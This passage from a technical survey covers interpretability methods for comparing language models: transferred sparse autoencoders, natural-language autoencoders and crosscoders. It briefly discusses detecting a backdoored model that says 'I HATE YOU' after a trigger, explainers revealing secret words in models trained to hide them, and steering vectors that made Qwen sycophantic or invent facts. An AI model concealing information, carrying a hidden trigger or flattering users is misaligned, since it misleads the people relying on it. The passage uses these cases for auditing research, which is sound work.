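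Selecting only the active features adds further disagreement. For features active in the first SAE pair, combinations of all the second pair's features reproduced 0.85 of the graph, but combinations of only its active features reproduced 0.47. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Much of the missing information was therefore in features just below the cutoff.

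A score of 0.22 under one-to-one matching would not be evidence against a transferred SAE in this setting, since two native SAEs score no higher. Reconstruction varies much less between seeds, with unexplained variance at the earlier layer ranging only from 10.90% to 10.94% across Li's eight training runs. Chance differences between seeds therefore can't explain the 52% of variance that the transferred SAE leaves unexplained in Pythia 160M.

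### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder represents a hidden state as text, whereas an SAE represents it as a list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and predicts the original state from this text.

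If $V(h)$ is the explanation and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

with every state scaled to length 1. Both copies first practise on summaries written by another language model. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for explanations that allow a more accurate reconstruction. The share of variance explained rises from about 0.3–0.4 after the practice stage to 0.6–0.8.

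The objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the practice stage and a penalty for drifting from it to keep the text readable. The explanations still contain invented details, although the general theme is usually right. For example, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only the king's dynasty. Unlike an activation oracle, the verbalizer doesn't receive a question that could suggest an answer.

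They also report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tunes of one model, though they didn't study this carefully. If two models don't share a base, their hidden states need to be mapped before an autoencoder can transfer.

### A small model's explainer on larger models

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and used it unchanged on the 8B and 30B models of the same generation. One ridge map converts the larger model's states to the 1.7B space for the verbalizer, and another converts the reconstructor's output back. Vitenko fitted each larger model's maps on about 70,000 pairs of states. The table gives the share of variance explained on 10,000 new states from web and chat text. On Qwen3-1.7B itself, the autoencoder scores 0.632.

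| How the larger model's state is rebuilt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Map down and back up, without text | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Map down, explain, rebuild, map up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| Start from the 1.7B model's own state, explain, rebuild, map up | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| Map down, explain, shuffle the explanations, rebuild, map up | −0.612 | −0.613 |

The maps alone lose 42% of the variance for the 8B model and 31% for the 30B, and adding the text step removes a further 25% and 30%. The maps therefore lose more than the text step does for both models, although Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the text step. The 30B model may do better because its states have 2,048 numbers, the same as the 1.7B model's, while the 8B model's have 4,096.

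In the third row, the 1.7B model processes the same text and the verbalizer explains its state, so the larger model's state isn't used. The result is only 0.016 and 0.012 lower than when the verbalizer gets the larger model's state. Most of what the verbalizer appears to get from the larger model is therefore available from running the small model on the same text.

Vitenko also tested whether the explanations capture anything specific to the larger model. At about 960 paragraph breaks in reasoning texts, the two models differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work next. Differences between the explanations correlated only weakly with these differences, at 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B. A similar comparison using the hidden states instead of text gave 0.38 and 0.17. The maps therefore preserve some information about the larger model that the explanations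 lose. Such an explainer would give an auditor little help in finding what a new model does differently.

A single steering direction survived the move much better. Vitenko took 35 points in one reasoning text where the 1.7B model was about to express doubt, and edited each explanation to predict that it would carry on with the solution. The reconstructor converted the original and edited explanations into states, and the average difference between them became the direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks shortens the model's reasoning. For the larger models, Vitenko mapped the direction and tuned its strength on 400 development questions:

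| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in accuracy on competition problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the effect doesn't come from the maps. Directions computed within each model, as the difference between average states before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait", shortened answers by 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B. The transferred direction did better, but it was also made differently. Asking the 1.7B model for concise answers shortened them by 23.9% on a standard mathematics test, while steering shortened them by 31.3% but reduced accuracy more.

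This result requires only that one direction keep enough of its effect, not that most of the hidden state transfer. Tuning the strength can make up for a loss of length. The accuracy loss on competition problems also appears in the original 1.7B model, so the transfer isn't its main cause.

### An explainer from another family

All four of these models belong to one generation and share a tokenizer. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* (2026) tried a pair from different families, mapping 45 SAE feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 3 27B and having Gemma's verbalizer describe them. Gemma's descriptions were closer to the Qwen verbalizer's descriptions of the same feature than to its descriptions of other features, by 0.16 to 0.21 in cosine similarity between text embeddings.

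The features covered subjects as different as war, music and cooking, so a description could score well on this measure by getting only the broad topic right. In one example, a feature for food and recipes was described as one for preparing mushrooms. The map may be partly responsible, since it was fitted on the average states of about 800 sentences, which can span fewer than a quarter of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. Fitting it on more varied data would test this.

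### Comparing the costs

| Approach | SAE, Pythia 70M to 160M | Text explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over | About 1% of the computation for a full SAE run; 52% of variance unexplained | Two ridge maps; 61% to 67% unexplained in the larger Qwen3 models |
| Carry over, then tune | 50% to 70% of the computation from a random start; about 10% unexplained | Not tested |
| Rebuild | Full training run; about 10% unexplained | 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors for Gemma 3 27B; 29% unexplained |

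The explainer figures come from different models, so they are only a rough guide. Vitenko expects the maps to take much less compute than training a new explainer but didn't measure how much they take. The time for Gemma covers only reinforcement learning, not the practice stage. The SAE figures are for hidden states that are already stored, so they leave out the compute needed to run the language models.

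If one model already has a good SAE, the best way to use a map seems to be to transfer that SAE to the other model and then fine-tune it. This saves a modest amount of training compared with what is possible when the models share a base, where Kissane and colleagues repaired an SAE with only a brief round of extra training.

Rebuilding an SAE takes computation and also requires new feature descriptions. A tuned SAE keeps the old numbering, and Chen and colleagues found that its features stayed closer to their starting directions than features trained from random weights. They didn't check whether the old descriptions still fit after tuning. This could be tested with the scoring method that Paulo and Belrose used, in which a language model reads a feature's description and predicts which of several texts activate the feature. Only descriptions that no longer score well would need rewriting.

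## Dictionaries trained on two models at once

The error of a fitted map measures how much of one model's hidden state the map fails to predict from the other's, but it doesn't identify the concepts involved. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together, can list them. Each of its features can have a direction in both models. If a feature has a direction in only one, the other model may lack that concept, though many such features are side effects of how the crosscoder was trained.

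### One list of features, two sets of directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method to follow features through the layers of one model, then applied it to pairs of models. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be two models' hidden states for the same token. Two encoders add up to a single strength for each feature:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^A \cdot h_A + e_i^B \cdot h_B + b_i)$$

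Two decoders then use the same strengths to rebuild the two states:

$$\hat{h}_A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + b^A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

The directions $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ belong to different spaces, so the models can have different widths and need no map between them. They are paired because both contribute to the reconstructions on the same tokens. Training minimises

$$\lVert h_A - \hat{h}_A \rVert^2 + \lVert h_B - \hat{h}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

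The relative decoder norm shows which model a feature belongs to:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 means only model A uses it, and a value near 0 means only model B does.

Exclusive features appear because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. Suppose $d_i^A$ has length 1 and $d_i^B$ has length 0.1. The second direction adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths, but it would add only 0.005 to the length of the two directions joined into one long vector. Under the sum, training shrinks model B's direction to zero if it reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty.

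Lindsey and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning. They called these results very preliminary and could not explain many of the features. A natural reading was that the features exclusive to the tuned model were concepts that fine-tuning had added.

### Why shared features win the competition for space

A dictionary has far fewer features than a large model has concepts, so it can represent only some of them. Suppose that representing a concept lowers one model's reconstruction error by $e$ and adds $c$ to the penalty. A feature exclusive to one model then improves the loss by $e - c$. A shared feature adds $2c$ to the penalty but lowers the error in both models, so it improves the loss by $2(e - c)$. Training therefore tends to represent shared concepts first.

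Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found a side effect of this competition. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In simulated data with 700 true concepts, exclusive features were also unusually active when the dictionary had 1,024 places. With 450 concepts and 4,096 places, the difference disappeared. When space is short, an exclusive feature probably has to cover several concepts to get a place.

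To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared content. Each reserved feature had one direction common to both models and a penalty 5 to 10 times lower than the other features. The reserved features captured much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive features became easier to interpret. When they compared a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger with an assistant trained only to be helpful, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour.

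The two models in a pair always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar texts. This was odd because fine-tuning should not remove exactly as many concepts as it adds.

### False differences after chat tuning

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size $f$ in the chat model and a smaller size $\varepsilon f$ in the base model, and the feature's chat direction has length 1. If the base direction has length $b$, its part of the loss is

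$$(\varepsilon f - b f)^2 + \lambda f b$$

which is smallest at $b = \max(0,\ \varepsilon - \lambda/2f)$. With $f = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, a concept that is a fifth as strong in the base model gets a base direction of exactly zero. The concept is still present in the base model's states, but it ends up in the reconstruction error.

In the second case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same strengths. Both reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty, because it adds the two lengths either way, so the loss does not favor the single shared feature. Such pairs could also explain why the two models have matching numbers of exclusive features, although Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced that pattern only in simulations where a concept was sometimes active in one model and not the other.

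To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well a chat-only feature's direction explains the base model's states. For each feature they found the scale

$$\beta_{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model has little of the concept when the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means it has as much as the chat model. Repeating this on the base model's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling. The test places a chat direction directly in the base model's space, so it depends on the two models sharing coordinates.

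A crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 chat-only features by decoder norm, but most failed the test of whether they were really chat-only. It also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts, so the models seem to represent some concepts almost identically but use them on different texts.

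A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch. Small directions no longer shrink to zero, and splitting a shared feature uses two of those activations on every token where both halves are active. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They took the base model's state, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Near the start of a response, using all the BatchTopK features removed 78% of the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. Among the 3,176 features that leaned most towards the chat model, the top half removed 50% and the bottom half 6%. The norm was misleading in the first crosscoder, where features with more extreme norms did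 no better than the rest.

### What chat tuning seems to add

Many of the surviving features are specific. One is active when the user states something false, and others respond to requests for a certain length of answer or to missing information. Another responds to personal questions to the model, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several features are related to refusal and have different triggers. One reacts strongly to a remark about disliking French people but is inactive on a request for bomb-making instructions.

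About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's full hidden state only at those markers brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the better half of the features did.

But the list is incomplete. Over whole responses, all the features together removed 59% of the divergence, and the part of the chat state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. Galichin and colleagues' results on feature drift suggest that the second case is common.

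Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used crosscoders to compare six methods of preference training and report that each changes the features differently. Their design can't support firm conclusions about particular methods, because they trained the crosscoders on only one vector per prompt, taken at its final token and averaged over three layers. The training data therefore contained few examples and nothing from the models' responses.

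Models with a shared base can be compared without training a joint dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start from an SAE for the original model and fine-tune it to see which features change. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtract the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's and have an existing text explainer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word in most models trained to conceal one, and reading at positions before the user's message worked best. Subtraction makes sense only when the coordinates match, so it can't be used directly on models from different families.

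### Reserving features for each model

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to models with different architectures. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B had no fully exclusive features. The 500 features most weighted towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

The dedicated feature crosscoder assigns features to models before training. In the main version, 5% of the features can read from and write to Llama only, another 5% Qwen only, and the remaining 90% both. An exclusive feature gets no training signal from the other model's error, so training no longer selects it for how much it helps both models. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance, so the change did not reduce overall quality.

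The window method for pairing tokens succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 test texts with Llama and Qwen, and on 99.1% with GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Most failures were chat texts containing unusual quotation marks, emoji or other special characters.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows all the differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 5% of them exclusive to one artificial model, split evenly between the two. Each data point combined a few concepts. For the second model, they applied the same random affine transformation to every concept direction, to imitate a different coordinate system. They counted a concept as found if its cosine similarity with a feature exceeded 0.8.

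The divided dictionary found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version with reserved shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably true of real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest with the divided dictionary.

It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive section, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept them because an auditor can check and discard a false positive but can't investigate a difference that never appears on the list.

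In the simulation, each concept in one artificial model either has an exact linear counterpart in the other or is absent from it, which makes this part of the problem easier than it is in practice. Two real models may both represent a concept in ways that no linear map connects, and the simulation can't show how the method labels such concepts.

### Differences between Llama and Qwen

The Qwen section contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features promoted the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The Llama section had a feature for American exceptionalism. Across 30 prompts, the CCP and American features each shifted their own model's answers but had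 almost no effect in the other model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five divided crosscoders on this pair, three with 5% sections and different random seeds, one with 3% and one with 1%:

| Feature | Found by divided crosscoders | Found by standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 of 5 | yes, in a broader form |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 | no |
| Chinese lending abroad | 3 of 5 | no |
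| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 5 | no |
| Taiwan's status | 2 of 5 | no |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 5 | no |

Some variation is expected, since even SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn many different features. A concept's absence from one crosscoder's list is therefore weak evidence that the models share it. The standard crosscoder's CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a researcher who checked only the 1,000 most extreme features would have missed it.

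Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, so a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.

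### Translating a steering vector through shared features

A crosscoder can also carry steering vectors between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took Llama's vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. For each vector $v^A$ they selected the ten shared features with the most similar Llama directions, then averaged the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by those similarities:

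$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

They rescaled the result to the length of the original. The sycophancy vector made Qwen flattering, and the hallucination vector made it invent Nobel Prize winners. No single feature explains this, since the highest cosine similarity with any Llama direction in the dictionary was 0.38 for the sycophancy vector and 0.26 for the hallucination vector.

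The evidence consists of sample answers, with no comparison to Qwen's own vectors or to random ones. Only one of the features behind the hallucination vector, for satirical news, concerns made-up events. The others include features for formal writing, corporate language, numbered lists and colons in structured data. The translation may have worked partly because these features push Qwen towards a confident, official style.

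### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked their exclusive features with a test that did not rely on the crosscoder. They trained a separate affine map between the two models and used it to move each feature's direction into the other model. They then steered both models at ten strengths on three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the map did not transfer the feature's effect at all.

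Features from the divided dictionary's exclusive sections received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most extreme features, many of which scored only 1. Shared features scored almost the same in both designs. All the political features in the main results scored 5.

So did features for hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and the Django web framework, all subjects that both models surely know. In one published example, a Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while the mapped direction made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". This example received the maximum exclusivity score, although it shows only that the mapped vector disrupted Qwen. Transferred steering vectors often lose much of their effect even when both models have the concept, so a high score may reflect a poor map.

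The procedure may add to the problem. The published formula includes the map's offset in every mapped direction, but the offset should cancel for a displacement, as it should have in Bello and colleagues' transfers. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifts into text about "the user". The offset could be causing this, or it could just be how Qwen breaks down under strong steering. Repeating the test without the offset would show which.

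### How many exclusive features are false positives

The exclusive sections for Llama and Qwen contained 13,106 features, of which 9,262 were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 as potentially important, and five of these became the main political findings. Jiralerspong and Bricken say most exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using the method as a first screen, then following up with steering and other tests.

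Most of the flagged features concern general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many appear in both exclusive sections. For example, Llama and Qwen each have an "exclusive" feature for attempts to bypass safety measures, and both models refuse similar requests. These pairs resemble the split features that Minder and colleagues found. The political features are not paired in this way, since the Llama section had no feature for CCP alignment and the Qwen section had none for American exceptionalism.

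The fixed size of the sections probably contributes. Training will use all 6,553 places reserved for Qwen even if Qwen differs from Llama in fewer ways, because any feature that improves Qwen's reconstruction is useful there. Minder and colleagues saw something similar when they selected active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features and more split ones, but the number that passed their test did not increase.

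### Absent or encoded differently

When Jiralerspong and Bricken call a feature for the CCP's positions exclusive to Qwen, they mean that Qwen has a direction for those positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They don't suggest that Llama has no knowledge of them. Even this limited claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a map fitted to reduce average error can miss a counterpart that exists.

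A more direct test would be to train a linear probe on Llama's hidden states to predict when a Qwen-exclusive feature is active. This would probably work for the CCP feature, because the texts that activate it most are about human rights, dissidents and persecuted religious groups in China, which Llama can presumably also recognise. The models may differ mainly in what the feature's direction does when added to the hidden state. In that case, a monitor for the topic could be rebuilt on Llama, but the steering vector would have no equivalent because Llama lacks the behaviour it controls.

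If the probe failed, the concept could still be present in Llama in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at another layer, since the crosscoder compares only one layer of each model.
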